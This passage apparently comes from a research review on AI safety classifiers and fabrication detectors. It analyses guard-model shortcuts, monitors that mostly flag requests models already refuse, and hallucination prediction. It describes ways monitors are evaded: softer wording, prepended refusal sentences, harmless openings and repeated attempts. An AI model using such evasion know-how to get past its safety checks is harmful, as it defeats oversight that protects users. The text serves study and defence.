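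The two systems also protected different models. Cunningham and colleagues argue that this matters little because robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. The 2025 paper's results support them. Attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model without safety training and 14% against one with it. An input classifier reduced the success rate to 2%, and adding an output-only classifier reduced it to 0.5%. Reading the prompt can evidently stop most attacks, at least when the operator tolerates many refusals. The prototype that faced the 2025 attackers refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

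The exchange classifier refused about half as much production traffic as the older system, so its lower vulnerability rate doesn't seem to come from greater strictness. However, the two figures come from the first week of each deployment, so the traffic wasn't the same. Reading the prompt and response together is a sound idea, but the evidence for it is encouraging but thin. A direct test would run one classifier twice on the same stored conversations, once with the prompt and once without it.

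### What the response adds to the prompt

Mishra and colleagues studied both ordinary and malicious prompts, with enough data for firmer statistics. They gave 6,000 prompts to seven open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with between 2 and 27 billion parameters. A judge model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, labeled each response by whether it complied with a malicious intent. Of the 41,944 labeled prompt-response pairs, 1,535 (3.66%) were harmful. Two people checked 1,050 of the pairs. The judge's labels matched the first person's on 95% of these and the second's on 93%, although the first person marked 161 responses as harmful and the second only 103.

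The prompts kept the labels from their source datasets, and 53% were labeled "malicious". These labels matched the response labels on only 50.46% of pairs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.06. At least 93% of the responses to malicious prompts were safe, so a filter that rejected every such prompt would block mostly safe interactions.

The low agreement makes the prompt label a poor way to judge whether a response is harmful, but the label is still a very good predictor of risk. With 53% malicious prompts and 3.66% harmful responses, agreement could not have exceeded 50.7%, even if every harmful response had followed a malicious prompt. The observed figure is just short of that limit, which implies that all but a few dozen of the 1,535 harmful responses did follow one. That works out to a harmful response rate of nearly 7% after malicious prompts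 and 0.2% or 0.3% after benign ones.

Both results depend on what the labels mean. About five in six malicious prompts come from collections of prompt injections, which are attempts to override a model's instructions. Many of these don't ask for anything dangerous, so a safe response doesn't necessarily show that the model held back. The judge's question also makes harm depend on the prompt, since a response can hardly comply with malicious intent if the user had none.

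The risk varies by model as well as by prompt. Of the 6,000 prompts, 509 got a harmful response from at least one model. Only 18 of those, or 3.5%, got one from all seven, and 159 got one from a single model. On 43 prompts, all three Gemma models failed and the other four didn't. A prompt-only predictor therefore has to account for which model will answer. The prompt still helps predict failure, because failures cluster on certain prompts. If each model had failed at its own rate on randomly chosen prompts, we would expect about 1,370 prompts to produce at least one failure and practically none to produce failures in all seven models.

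Mishra and colleagues then fine-tuned five classifiers on prompt-response pairs and tested each one on the prompt alone and again with the full response. In the test set, 3.56% of pairs were harmful, so random guessing would give an AUPRC of about 0.036.

| Fine-tuned classifier | AUPRC, prompt only | AUPRC, prompt and response | Precision, prompt only | Precision, prompt and response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
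| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.444 | 0.683 | 0.465 | 0.644 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | 0.459 | 0.646 | 0.459 | 0.613 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.052 | 0.885 | 0.071 | 0.749 |
| WildGuard | 0.379 | 0.685 | 0.490 | 0.576 |
| LAYA | 0.510 | 0.706 | 0.478 | 0.603 |

Every classifier improved when given the response as well as the prompt. For four of the five, AUPRC rose by 0.19 to 0.31. More than half of the interactions these four would block based on the prompt alone are safe. Adding the response lowers that share to 36–42%.

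Llama Guard gained far more, but its prompt-only score is probably a poor measure of how much information prompts contain. It was trained on inputs that included responses, so a prompt alone is unlike anything it learned from. Without responses, it flagged almost every pair at the threshold chosen for full responses. The other four classifiers show that the same prompts carry a usable signal. None of the five was trained on prompts alone, and a classifier that was might score higher than any of the prompt-only figures in the table.

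The study measures how much the response adds to a classifier that already has the prompt. It has no response-only condition, so it doesn't show how much the prompt helps a classifier that already has the response. Llama Guard might reach 0.885 without the prompt, or it might fall well short, and anyone choosing between an output-only and an input-conditioned detector needs to know which. Some studies test guard models without the prompt, including *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), which covers Southeast Asian languages.

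In the same data, roughly 490 of the prompts received harmful responses from some models and safe ones from others. That is enough to compute a within-prompt AUROC, which would measure how well the classifiers distinguish harmful from safe responses when the prompt is the same. Mishra and colleagues report only pooled figures.

### How early the response becomes informative

Mishra and colleagues also truncated the responses to measure how much of each one the classifiers needed. With the first 30% of the response, the classifiers reached about 85% to 95% of their AUPRC on complete responses, and for four of them most of the improvement came within the first 10%. A likely reason is that many responses open with either a refusal or an agreement such as "Sure!"

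These percentages overstate the response's contribution because they include performance that comes from the prompt. LAYA reaches 72% of its full AUPRC before reading any of the response, so reaching 90% would mean it had made a little under two thirds of the gain available from the response. Llama Guard is a clearer example because it starts with almost none of its full AUPRC. After 30% of the response, its AUPRC is about 0.78, and it has made 87% of its total gain.

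An operator could use early detection to stop a harmful response before it is complete, though the user may already have seen part of it. Mishra and colleagues did not test such a system end to end, so they have no figures for how many safe responses it would cut off. They also point out that an attacker who knew about the checks could ask for a harmless opening. Early detection works on their data partly because the models did not disguise the openings of harmful responses.

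### Comparing prompt risk with response risk

*From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) compares the severity of harmful content in prompts and responses. Trained annotators wrote 1,250 prompts, and the researchers sent each to GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 with content filters turned off. Annotators then rated every prompt and response on the same scale, from 0 (safe) to 3 (high severity), for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The response was less severe than the prompt in 61% of cases, equally severe in 36% and more severe in 3%.

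Most of the 36% are safe answers to safe prompts. Of the 854 harmful prompts, 763 got a less severe response, 83 an equally severe one and 8 a more severe one. Sexual prompts led to sexual content in the response 25% of the time, while prompts in the other three categories led to the same kind of harm 7% to 11% of the time.

If an operator reviewed only the responses to harmful prompts, they would catch 109 of the 141 harmful responses in this dataset, a recall of 77%, and 13% of the responses they reviewed would be harmful. The 32 harmful responses they would miss all followed safe prompts. Of these, 29 had low severity, three had medium severity and none had high severity. In one case, the prompt was a neutral sentence about the thumbscrew, a historical torture instrument, and the model added a description of how the device crushes fingers.

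The prompt predicts harmful responses much less well in Hu and colleagues' data than in Mishra and colleagues' data. Harmful responses followed 12.8% of harmful prompts and 8.1% of safe ones, a ratio of only 1.6, compared with more than twenty in the other study. The studies' different definitions of harm probably account for much of this gap. Hu and colleagues rate how graphic or hateful the text is, and a model can produce graphic text in answer to an innocent question. Mishra and colleagues ask whether the model went along with a bad request. A developer has to choose between these definitions before deciding how much weight a detector should give the prompt.

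Hu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 600 public prompts and six models, using GPT-5 as the grader. For xAI's grok-4, 27% of harmful prompts and 14% of safe ones led to harmful responses. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b the figures were 7.4% and 8.6%, so knowing whether a prompt was harmful barely helped predict whether the response would be. These rates are uncertain because the grader was much worse at detecting harmful responses than harmful prompts. On the human-labeled data, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.87 for prompts and 0.31 for responses. Its accuracy was slightly higher for responses, but only because most of them are safe.

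Many of the errors came from educational or explanatory passages, and many others from individual words that sounded harmful. Part of the drop in F1 occurred because harmful labels were about six times rarer among responses than among prompts, which lowers precision even for an equally good grader. The published figures imply similar false positive rates, 4.1% for prompts and 4.8% for responses. If the grader had kept its prompt error rates when judging responses, the rarity of harmful labels would still have lowered its F1 to about 0.56. The rest of the drop comes mainly from recall, which fell from 92% to 48%.

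## How a prompt can mislead a safety classifier

A classifier that receives both the prompt and the response can still base its verdict almost entirely on the prompt. Training encourages this whenever harmful prompts and harmful responses tend to occur together in the data. Suppose a training set has 500 harmful prompts, 450 of them followed by harmful responses, and 500 safe prompts, 10 of them followed by harmful responses. A classifier that copied the prompt's label would be right on 940 of the 1,000 pairs. With the usual log loss, the penalty that training reduces, a classifier that uses only the overall share of harmful responses averages 0.69. One that also uses the kind of prompt averages 0.21, so most of the possible improvement is available without using the responses.

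The classifier also learns a base rate that may be badly wrong in use. In this example, 90% of responses to harmful prompts are harmful, whereas Mishra and colleagues found at most 7% in their data. (Fabrication detectors can take a similar shortcut through the question.)

In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) measured the shortcut in their own guard model, which scores each token of a response as it appears. Its training data had 144,721 unsafe responses, and 98% of them were harmful from the first token, so the guard rarely had to detect a response turning harmful. The test set had 332 pairs of responses, each pair answering the same prompt, with one response that turned harmful partway through and one that stayed safe. The guard flagged only the harmful response in 13.9% of pairs, both responses in 45.8%, and neither in 40.4%. When it flagged a harmful response, it typically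 did so 40 tokens before the harm began.

The guard flagged only the unsafe twin in 46 pairs and never flagged only the safe one. A guard that ignored the responses would have given both twins the same verdict in every pair, so this one was getting some information from the responses. Lenin and colleagues nonetheless take the fact that it never flagged the safe twin alone as a sign that it was judging the prompt. The 86% of pairs that got matching verdicts are better evidence of a shortcut, although the guard may have missed some late-starting harm because it had seen so little of it in training.

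### The four-cell test

To expose a prompt shortcut, a test needs prompts and responses whose labels disagree. Crossing the two labels gives four cells.

| | Safe response | Harmful response |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe prompt** | A guard that grades the prompt is right by luck | A guard that grades the prompt misses the harm |
| **Harmful prompt** | A guard that grades the prompt raises a false alarm | A guard that grades the prompt is right by luck |

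A safety classifier can score well without reading the response if the benchmark mostly pairs safe prompts with safe responses and harmful prompts with harmful responses. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), which tested seven safety judges in Chinese, shows that recall can also be misleading. Most of the judges caught a larger share of harmful responses when the prompt used a role-play jailbreak such as "Developer Mode". But one of them, PolyGuard, also flagged at least 98.66% of the safe responses to three such jailbreaks.

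*SEA-SafeguardBench* includes a four-cell test of Llama Guard 3 8B, which labels the prompt and the response separately. The researchers ran the test once normally and once with the prompt withheld only when the model labeled the response, so any difference between the runs comes from the response labels.

| True labels | Guard's labels | With prompt | Without prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe prompt, safe response | Both correct | 87% | Little change |
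| Safe prompt, harmful response | At least one wrong | Over 99% | Little change |
| Harmful prompt, safe response | Harmful, harmful | 4% | 1% |
| Harmful prompt, harmful response | Harmful, safe | 16% | 26% |
| Harmful prompt, harmful response | Both correct | 55% | 45% |

(The 45% follows from the other figures, since the prompt labels are the same in both runs.) When both the prompt and the response were harmful, the guard's remaining errors were calling both texts safe (25% of cases) and calling only the prompt safe (4%). When the prompt was harmful and the response was safe, the guard called both texts safe in 41% of pairs, misclassifying the prompt.

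A harmful prompt made the guard more likely to call the response harmful, whether or not the response was. *SEA-SafeguardBench* calls this shortcut reasoning. But hiding the prompt lowered the false alarm rate by three points in one cell and the correct detection rate by ten points in another. A higher threshold for responses to harmful prompts would also have lowered both rates. These figures show that the prompt shifts the verdict, but not that it makes the guard worse at telling harmful responses from harmless ones.

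The failure on more than 99% of harmful responses to safe prompts is much larger, but the prompts don't seem to be the cause, because the guard's verdicts on these responses hardly changed when the prompts were withheld. The labels are a more likely explanation. Annotators could mark a text as "sensitive", and the benchmark counts sensitive prompts as safe but sensitive responses as harmful, so a pair in which both are sensitive counts as a harmful response to a safe prompt. Sensitive labels are most common in a subset about local taboos, where Llama Guard 3 had an AUPRC of 0.67 on English responses, compared with 0.92 on general material. This is a serious weakness, but mostly in judging cultural content.

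### Monitors that catch what the model refuses

Relying on the prompt can mislead a safety classifier because the prompts that look most harmful can be the least likely to get a harmful response. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) took 647 harmful requests from three benchmarks and prepared indirect, direct and blunt versions of each, all with the same intent. Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT responded to every version eight times, and Karne counted a request as answered if the model complied at least once. The model answered 340 of the indirect requests, 71 of the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones.

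The model always refused 344 requests when they were worded bluntly but answered them at least once when they were worded more softly. Two automated graders judged the answers against the original requests and agreed that the model had given at least one harmful answer to 297 of them, so the softer wording had not made those requests harmless.

Seven monitors scored the same requests, each with a threshold that flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary prompts. The four text guards read only the request, while the other three read the model's activations as it processed the request. Latent Guard, for example, measures whether those activations are closer to the average for harmful prompts or for harmless ones. The recall figures here are for the indirect versions.

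| Monitor | Recall on refused requests | Recall on answered requests | Missed, of the 344 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 261 |

Every monitor did better on the requests the model refused. The gap for gpt-oss-safeguard was small here, but with direct wording its recall was 78% on refused requests and 39% on answered ones.

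Across the three wordings, Llama Guard 3 flagged more requests as the model answered fewer. It flagged 15% of the indirect requests and 94% of the blunt ones, while the model answered 53% and 2% of them, respectively. A detector that used the guard's verdict as evidence of a bad response would be most likely to raise an alarm when the model was most likely to refuse. On a benchmark of blunt requests, the guard's recall would look excellent, but the model would answer only about 6 of the 609 requests the guard flagged.

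Karne attributes the pattern to explicitness, or how openly a request states its aim, which both the model and the monitors treat as a sign of harm. In one experiment, Karne left the text of indirect requests that the model had answered unchanged, but shifted Qwen3Guard's activations by the average difference between indirect and blunt wording. The share of requests it flagged rose from 26% to 100%. A shift calculated from harmless requests alone raised the share to 96%, so the guard was responding largely to bluntness itself.

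*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) treats a model's refusals as a detector to compare monitors against. The team, which is separate from the Mishra and colleagues cited above, tested 15 open models on 2,248 reworded prompts, 1,712 of them harmful. The median model refused 32% of the harmful prompts and 4.5% of the harmless ones. For each model, the team set every monitor's threshold so that the monitor flagged as many harmless prompts as the model had refused.

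One study compared 38 ways of detecting harm from a model's activations, either at the end of the user's instruction or just before the model's reply. At the end of the instruction, Latent Guard caught 23% of harmful prompts, fewer than refusal did. A linear probe trained on 2,000 examples of each class caught 31.5%, about the same as refusal. Two text-only classifiers trained on the same examples caught 24% using word frequencies and 33% using sentence embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning). The activations at that point gave the probe no overall advantage over ordinary text classification.

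Using a reading taken just before the reply, Latent Guard caught 44%, but it appears to have done so by detecting the model's decision on whether to refuse. The researchers tested this on prompts that one model refused and another answered. If a monitor judged only the prompt, its verdicts should not tend to match its own model's decision. The late readings did match it, as did every reading that clearly outperformed refusal overall.

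The late version of Latent Guard flagged a median of 94% of the harmful prompts that the model refused and 18% of those it answered. If the monitor runs alongside a model that can refuse, it helps only by flagging prompts the model would answer. The model answered 68% of harmful prompts, so the monitor's useful flags cover 12% of all harmful prompts. This probably overstates the benefit, because the study counted a reply as an answer unless it contained a phrase from a list of refusals. In an audit of 135 replies to harmful prompts that were counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help, and most of the others were partial, sanitized or differently worded refusals.

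A monitor that fires mainly on requests the model refuses is still useful as a backup, because the model may not refuse every time. If it complies with a request one time in ten, eight attempts have a 43% chance of all being refused, and an attacker can keep trying. The monitor can also estimate early, with little compute, whether the model will refuse. But it isn't an independent check, and adding more monitors of the same kind helps little. In Karne's tests, flagging a request when either of the two best monitors flagged it cut the misses from 153 to 108, but raised the false positive rate to 1.8%. The best single monitor missed 116 at that same rate.

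An independent classifier can catch more harmful prompts than refusal does. In the comparison by Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, Llama Guard 3 caught 39.5% of harmful prompts, with a median gain over refusal of about seven percentage points. None of the monitors in either study read the response, so these results don't show how well a detector that reads it would do.

### Changing the training data

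Karne tested whether different training data would stop a guard from relying on wording. Before any extra training, Qwen3Guard caught 24% of the answered indirect requests in a held-out set. Training on harmful requests in all three wordings raised this to 98%, but the guard then flagged 16% of harmless requests with indirect wording. Adding harmless requests in the same three wordings reduced that false positive rate to 1.1%, with recall at 89%. An obvious remedy, adding safe prompts that merely sound harmful, backfired. In one version, the guard caught only 3.5% of the answered requests because it had learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of safety.

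The same reasoning supports training response classifiers on all four combinations of harmful or harmless prompts and harmful or safe responses, so that neither kind of prompt always comes with the same response label. But including all four isn't enough if each contains only one kind of response. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, counted the labels in WildGuardMix, the dataset used to train WildGuard. Of its 21,286 responses to harmful prompts, 12,945 are safe, but 10,651 of those are refusals, while none of the harmful responses is a refusal.

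WildGuard appears to have learned to treat responses that open with a refusal as safe, even when harmful content follows. In one test, three refusal sentences, such as "I apologize, but I cannot fulfill your request", were each added to the start of harmful responses. At least one of the three changed WildGuard's verdict from harmful to safe on 38% of the responses, compared with under 1% for three neutral sentences. Two guards trained on Aegis 2.0 data, where safe responses also include explanations and offers of other help, changed their verdicts on only about 5%. The more varied data may not be the cause, since the guards differ in other ways too.

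Feng and colleagues also reduced the problem without retraining. They switched off a small share of the internal components in seven guards, and the average rate of changed verdicts fell from 16% to 3%. Guards still need more varied training examples, because models trained as Yuan and colleagues describe increasingly answer risky prompts safely and usefully instead of refusing. A guard that classifies only refusals as safe would block those answers.

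None of these experiments adds the four combinations of safe or harmful prompts and responses to the training data one at a time. It is therefore unclear how many harmful responses to safe prompts a guard model needs in training, or whether adding them would fix failures like Llama Guard 3's.

Training a guard on contrasting responses to the same prompt is a more direct remedy, since the prompt can't help the guard tell them apart. Lenin and colleagues first tried adding 19,033 borderline safe responses without harmful counterparts, which halved the false positive rate but lowered recall by 17 points. They then trained on matched pairs written by different models, and accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 13.9% to 88%. Yet the average F1 score on six public benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points, probably in part because the guard had learned to recognize the models' writing styles.

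For the final version, the same model wrote both responses in each pair. The released guard averages the weights of the original and retrained guards. Its F1 rose from 72.8 to 83.6, and its false positives fell from 1,465 to 912. This is the best evidence for any of the remedies, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the pairs. The team designed the new examples around errors on the same six benchmarks, and some of the examples targeted other problems, such as innocent uses of violent words.

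Matched pairs are also useful for testing. *SafeRI* (2026) describes a classifier that monitors responses as they are generated, and tests it on safe and unsafe openings of responses to the same prompts. The classifier caught 92% of the unsafe openings with 88.5% precision, so it was clearly using the responses. But the safe openings refused or redirected the request while the unsafe ones agreed to it, so a classifier that only recognized refusals could also do well on this test.

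### Hiding the prompt or scoring it separately

A developer could hide the prompt in a random share of training examples. On those examples, the guard could reduce its loss only by reading the response. On the rest, the prompt would still be a useful shortcut, so the guard might learn to judge responses alone but still rely on the prompt whenever one was present. Hiding the prompt would also make some labels impossible to predict, such as the label for "I agree!" after a hateful claim. The closest evidence is the prompt-removal test in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, but that test removed prompts from the input of an already trained guard, so it doesn't show what training with hidden prompts would do.

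A simpler approach is to tell the guard to ignore the request. *SentGuard* (2026), a guard that checks responses sentence by sentence, is instructed to judge only the current response and not the user's query. Running the four-cell test on the same guard with and without such an instruction would show whether it works.

The remaining option is to score the prompt and the response with separate classifiers and combine the scores in a small formula, such as the logistic regression that Janes and her co-authors use. The operator can then see how much weight the prompt gets and adjust it when base rates change. But an output-only classifier can't interpret responses that make sense only with the prompt. Anthropic designed its exchange classifier to interpret such responses.

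A fair test would compare the combined scores with those of a single classifier trained on the same pairs, and report results for each of the four cells. Karne's results on combining monitors don't show how this comparison would turn out, because all of those monitors read requests and so tended to miss the same ones. A response classifier might make different mistakes. Lenin and colleagues have built both a prompt guard and a response guard, but leave evaluating them together to future work.

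## Detecting fabrication from the question and from the answer

A fabrication detector can also score well by learning which prompts tend to produce fabrications. This shortcut is harder to distinguish from real detection skill than it is for other kinds of misbehavior. Some questions are far more likely than others to lead to fabrication, and a model's activations may carry information about which ones it can answer.

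### Why the risk depends on the question

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a statistical reason why the risk varies. They consider arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern a model could learn. Their main example is birthdays. Knowing a million people's birthdays doesn't help predict the next person's, so a model that never saw that person's birthday in training can only guess.

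A method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953 can estimate how many birthdays the model has never seen, using the birthdays that appear only once in its training data. Suppose the data contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, and 200 of them are about people who come up only once. The chance that the next such statement would be about someone new is roughly 200 in 1,000, or 20%.

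Kalai and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on the error rate of a base model, which is a language model that has only learned to predict text and has had no further training as an assistant. With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them that concern once-seen facts, m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), and δ measures miscalibration, which this kind of training tends to keep small. If s is 20% and N is 100 million, the two middle terms are about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so the bound is about 18% minus δ. With a million examples, the third term grows to nearly 12 points. They also prove that some calibrated model has an error rate no higher than about s, so the bound is close to the best possible.

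These errors are very uneven across people. A model that has memorized its training data makes no mistakes about the people whose birthdays appear there, and is almost always wrong when it guesses about anyone else. Large models rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong, but when the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

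A prompt-only predictor with a list of the people in the training data could therefore forecast nearly every error of this kind before the model answered. It would need the list because the risk depends on the model as well as the question. DeepSeek-V3 also failed to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in all ten trials, while R1, the same company's reasoning model, counts letters reliably.

The theorem covers base models and assumes that users' questions come from the same distribution as the training data. It doesn't make fabrication inevitable, since a model that always answers "I don't know" never fabricates. Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks discourage that answer by scoring it the same as a wrong one.

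### Two estimates from one model

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic had already tried to get such forecasts from the model itself. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), they studied two estimates, one made before the model answers and one made after.

The first is P(IK), where IK means "I know", the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated from the question alone. The team sampled 30 answers to each training question and checked them. If 20 were right, they put the question in the training set 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". They then added an extra output to the model and trained it to predict these labels at the last token of the question.

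The second is P(True), the probability that a particular answer is correct. The model receives the question, one of its own answers, and the options "True" and "False", and P(True) is the probability it assigns to "True". On short-answer tasks, this worked better when the model first saw five of its own answers to the question. If the question asks who was the third president of the United States, the five answers might be James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson twice, John Adams and George Washington.

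After training on trivia, a 52-billion-parameter model separated new trivia questions it usually got right from those it usually got wrong with an AUROC of 0.864. Its AUROC was 0.928 on arithmetic, but only 0.687 on writing Python functions and 0.606 on filling in the missing last word of a passage. Adding those three tasks to the training data raised the scores to 0.987, 0.881 and 0.853 respectively. P(IK), the model's predicted probability that it knows the answer, also rose when the prompt contained helpful material. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included an encyclopedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame.

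Kadavath and colleagues tested whether P(IK) just measures how hard a question is for any model by comparing two models, A and B, with the same design but different training data. On 650 questions that only A got right, the average P(IK) was 0.463 for A and 0.409 for B. On 826 questions that only B got right, it was 0.408 for A and 0.477 for B. Each model's average was higher on the questions it got right, but only by five to seven percentage points.

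They also trained each model to predict the other's success. B predicted A's successes as well as A did, both with an AUROC of 0.863. B predicted its own successes somewhat better than A did, with an AUROC of 0.872 against 0.846. A different model reading the same question could evidently get most of the signal in P(IK).

### Subtracting what the question predicts

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, propose a way to measure that shared part, the Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE). They separate question-side information, such as the topic and format of a question, from model-side information, such as whether this particular model has the fact it needs. The method has four steps:

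1. Ask the tested model a set of questions and record whether each answer is right.
2. Train a probe on the model's activations just before it answers, to predict these labels.
3. Train a second classifier to predict the same labels from the output of a separate sentence encoder, a small network that turns the question into a list of numbers representing its meaning.
4. Subtract the second classifier's AUROC, which is the AQE, from the probe's.

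The encoder has 22.7 million parameters and no access to the tested model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. If it predicts the model's errors well, the questions must contain enough information to predict them. Seo and colleagues attribute any improvement the probe makes over the encoder to the model's awareness of its own knowledge.

They tested this on three sets of short factual questions, ParaRel, Mintaka and HotpotQA, and on Explain, which asks for descriptions of a subject. They then made harder versions by removing question types that are easy to guess or by training and testing on separate subject areas.

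| Test | Encoder (AQE) | Probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.062 |
| ParaRel, separate domains | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.128 |
| Mintaka | 0.667 | 0.771 | 0.104 |
| Mintaka, fewer types and separate domains | 0.616 | 0.728 | 0.112 |
| HotpotQA | 0.701 | 0.806 | 0.104 |
| HotpotQA, fewer types | 0.554 | 0.732 | 0.178 |
| Explain | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.153 |
| Explain, separate domains | 0.619 | 0.686 | 0.067 |

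(The paper prints differences of 0.085 for the original Mintaka and 0.122 for the original HotpotQA, apparently because it subtracted scores that belong to another dataset. The table uses the matching ones.)

On the original ParaRel, the encoder comes within about six points of the probe. When the test questions come from new domains, the probe loses 18 points and the encoder loses 25. A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama shows the same pattern, with its probe falling from 0.899 to 0.687.

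One cause is the domain shortcut. Llama answers nearly all questions correctly in some ParaRel domains and nearly all incorrectly in others, so recognizing the domain is often enough to predict the label. The shortcut fails for a question about Abraham Lincoln if the model can answer questions about Lincoln but few others about history.

The format of a question can be just as informative. On Mintaka, Llama gets 73% of yes-or-no questions right and 40% of those that ask for a number. A model could get about half of the yes-or-no questions right by guessing. Similarly, as Owain Evans pointed out to Kadavath and colleagues, a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 could be right about 75% of the time by picking at random. An extreme case is SelfAware, a dataset that labels questions such as "Do you like to go to the mountains?" as unanswerable. The label is the same for every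 model, so predicting it takes only reading comprehension.

Other shortcuts come from errors in the labels. In ParaRel, the only accepted answer to a question about Daniel Bernoulli's field is "physics", although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. If many questions about people's fields have this flaw, a probe can learn to predict "wrong" for any such question. This would raise its score, but correcting the answer key would remove the gain.

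Even the length of the question might predict errors. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, a 2026 paper on predicting fabrication before the model answers, includes a baseline that only counts the words in the question and its context. This baseline takes almost no compute and would show whether a detector's accuracy could come from a shortcut as simple as length.

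Seo and colleagues also tested a much simpler signal. They told the model to answer in one word and averaged the probabilities of its most likely first tokens. On ParaRel, this confidence score had an AUROC of 0.692 in the original test and 0.731 with separate domains, where it beat the probe. A single number can carry little information about the topic, which may be why the score did not fall when the domains were separated. It did not beat the probe on Explain, where the answers are longer.

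### What the subtraction leaves out

The main weakness of AQE is that AUROCs are not additive. In the earlier example with low-risk and high-risk prompts, using the alarm together with the prompt type raised the AUROC from 0.848 to 0.955. AQE would therefore attribute only 0.107 to the alarm, although the alarm's AUROC by itself is 0.375 above chance.

An AUROC also cannot exceed 1, so the probe has less room to beat the encoder when the encoder does well. The probe could have beaten the encoder by at most 0.174 on the original ParaRel, but by up to 0.424 with separate domains. Seo and colleagues take the larger difference in the second test as a sign that the probe uses more model-side information once the shortcuts are gone, but the extra room could also explain it.

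Another way to combine the evidence gives the opposite answer. Suppose the question-side and model-side evidence are independent, and each produces scores that follow bell curves of equal width for right and wrong answers. Then the AUROCs combine as

z(both)² = z(question)² + z(model)²,

where z(A) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction A of the area to its left. Under this formula, the model-side evidence in ParaRel would have an AUROC of about 0.78 in the original test and 0.69 with separate domains. The assumptions are probably wrong in detail, but they show that even the direction of the change depends on how one does the calculation.

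AQE also assumes that the encoder has learned too few facts to overlap with what the tested model has learned. The encoder may not have learned Einstein's birthday, but it could still detect that Einstein is a common name, which takes far less storage. By Kalai and colleagues' argument, whether a model can answer a question depends largely on how often the subject appears in its training data. Models trained on similar text will mostly learn the same famous facts. If the encoder detects fame, subtracting its score removes real information about what the tested model has learned.

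The ParaRel results suggest that fame isn't the main explanation there. Questions about famous people are easier to answer in most domains, so an encoder that relied on fame should have kept much of its accuracy in new domains, but its accuracy fell to 0.576. The encoder seems to have learned mostly which domains had many wrong answers, although the link between fame and correct answers could also differ between domains.

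The encoder could also miss features of a question that a larger model would detect, such as how many reasoning steps it requires. Then AQE would be too low, and some of the probe's apparent self-knowledge would come from the question. If a probe barely beats a small encoder, we can't conclude that it detects anything about the model, but the exact difference between them doesn't measure self-knowledge.

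A high AQE is not always a defect. Suppose a company's help desk gets the same mix of questions every month, and its model is reliable on billing but not on tax. Sending tax questions to a person prevents many fabrications, whether or not the predictor uses any information about the model's internal state. But the predictor could become less accurate if the mix of questions changes or a new version of the model is good at tax. The fall from 0.826 to 0.576 shows how much worse such a predictor can perform on unfamiliar topics.

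### Whether to answer, and which answer to trust

Suppose a model gets one question right 90% of the time and another right 10% of the time, and users ask both equally often. A predictor that uses only these two rates has a pooled AUROC of 0.90. An operator could use it to let the model answer only the first question, which would raise accuracy from 50% to 90%. But if the model has written ten answers to the second question and one is right, the predictor can't help find it because it gives all ten the same score.

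An operator can use P(IK) to decide when a system should decline, look something up or pass the question to a person. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the standard for answering in the instructions. With a confidence target of 90%, for instance, a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses nine, and "I don't know" scores zero. The expected score for answering is then positive only if the chance of being right is above 90%.

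Choosing among several answers to one question requires an estimate like P(True), which depends on the specific answer. Kadavath and colleagues found that answers with a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be correct than answers in general. Part of that difference could come from the questions, though, because selecting high-scoring answers also tends to select easier questions.

Within-prompt AUROC avoids this problem, so it is a cleaner test than AQE for detectors that read the answer; AQE covers only predictors that run before the answer exists. But within-prompt AUROC leaves out questions that the model always gets wrong. Declining to answer those questions would help, while choosing among the model's answers can't.

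When a system has written a single answer and must decide whether to show it with a warning, it can use both the question's risk and the answer's score.

### Newer probes and leaked answers

In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) improve on ordinary probes by inserting a few trainable vectors among those that represent the input text, usually at the beginning. They train these vectors together with a linear probe and keep the language model's weights fixed. The added vectors change the model's activations in ways that make errors easier to detect.

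They tested three sizes of Qwen3 on trivia, grade-school math and medical exam questions. PEP reliably beat the ordinary linear probe in eight of the nine combinations. With the largest model, AUROC rose from 0.755 to 0.868 on trivia, from 0.704 to 0.783 on math and from 0.737 to 0.838 on medicine. The exception was the smallest model on medicine, where both methods were close to chance.

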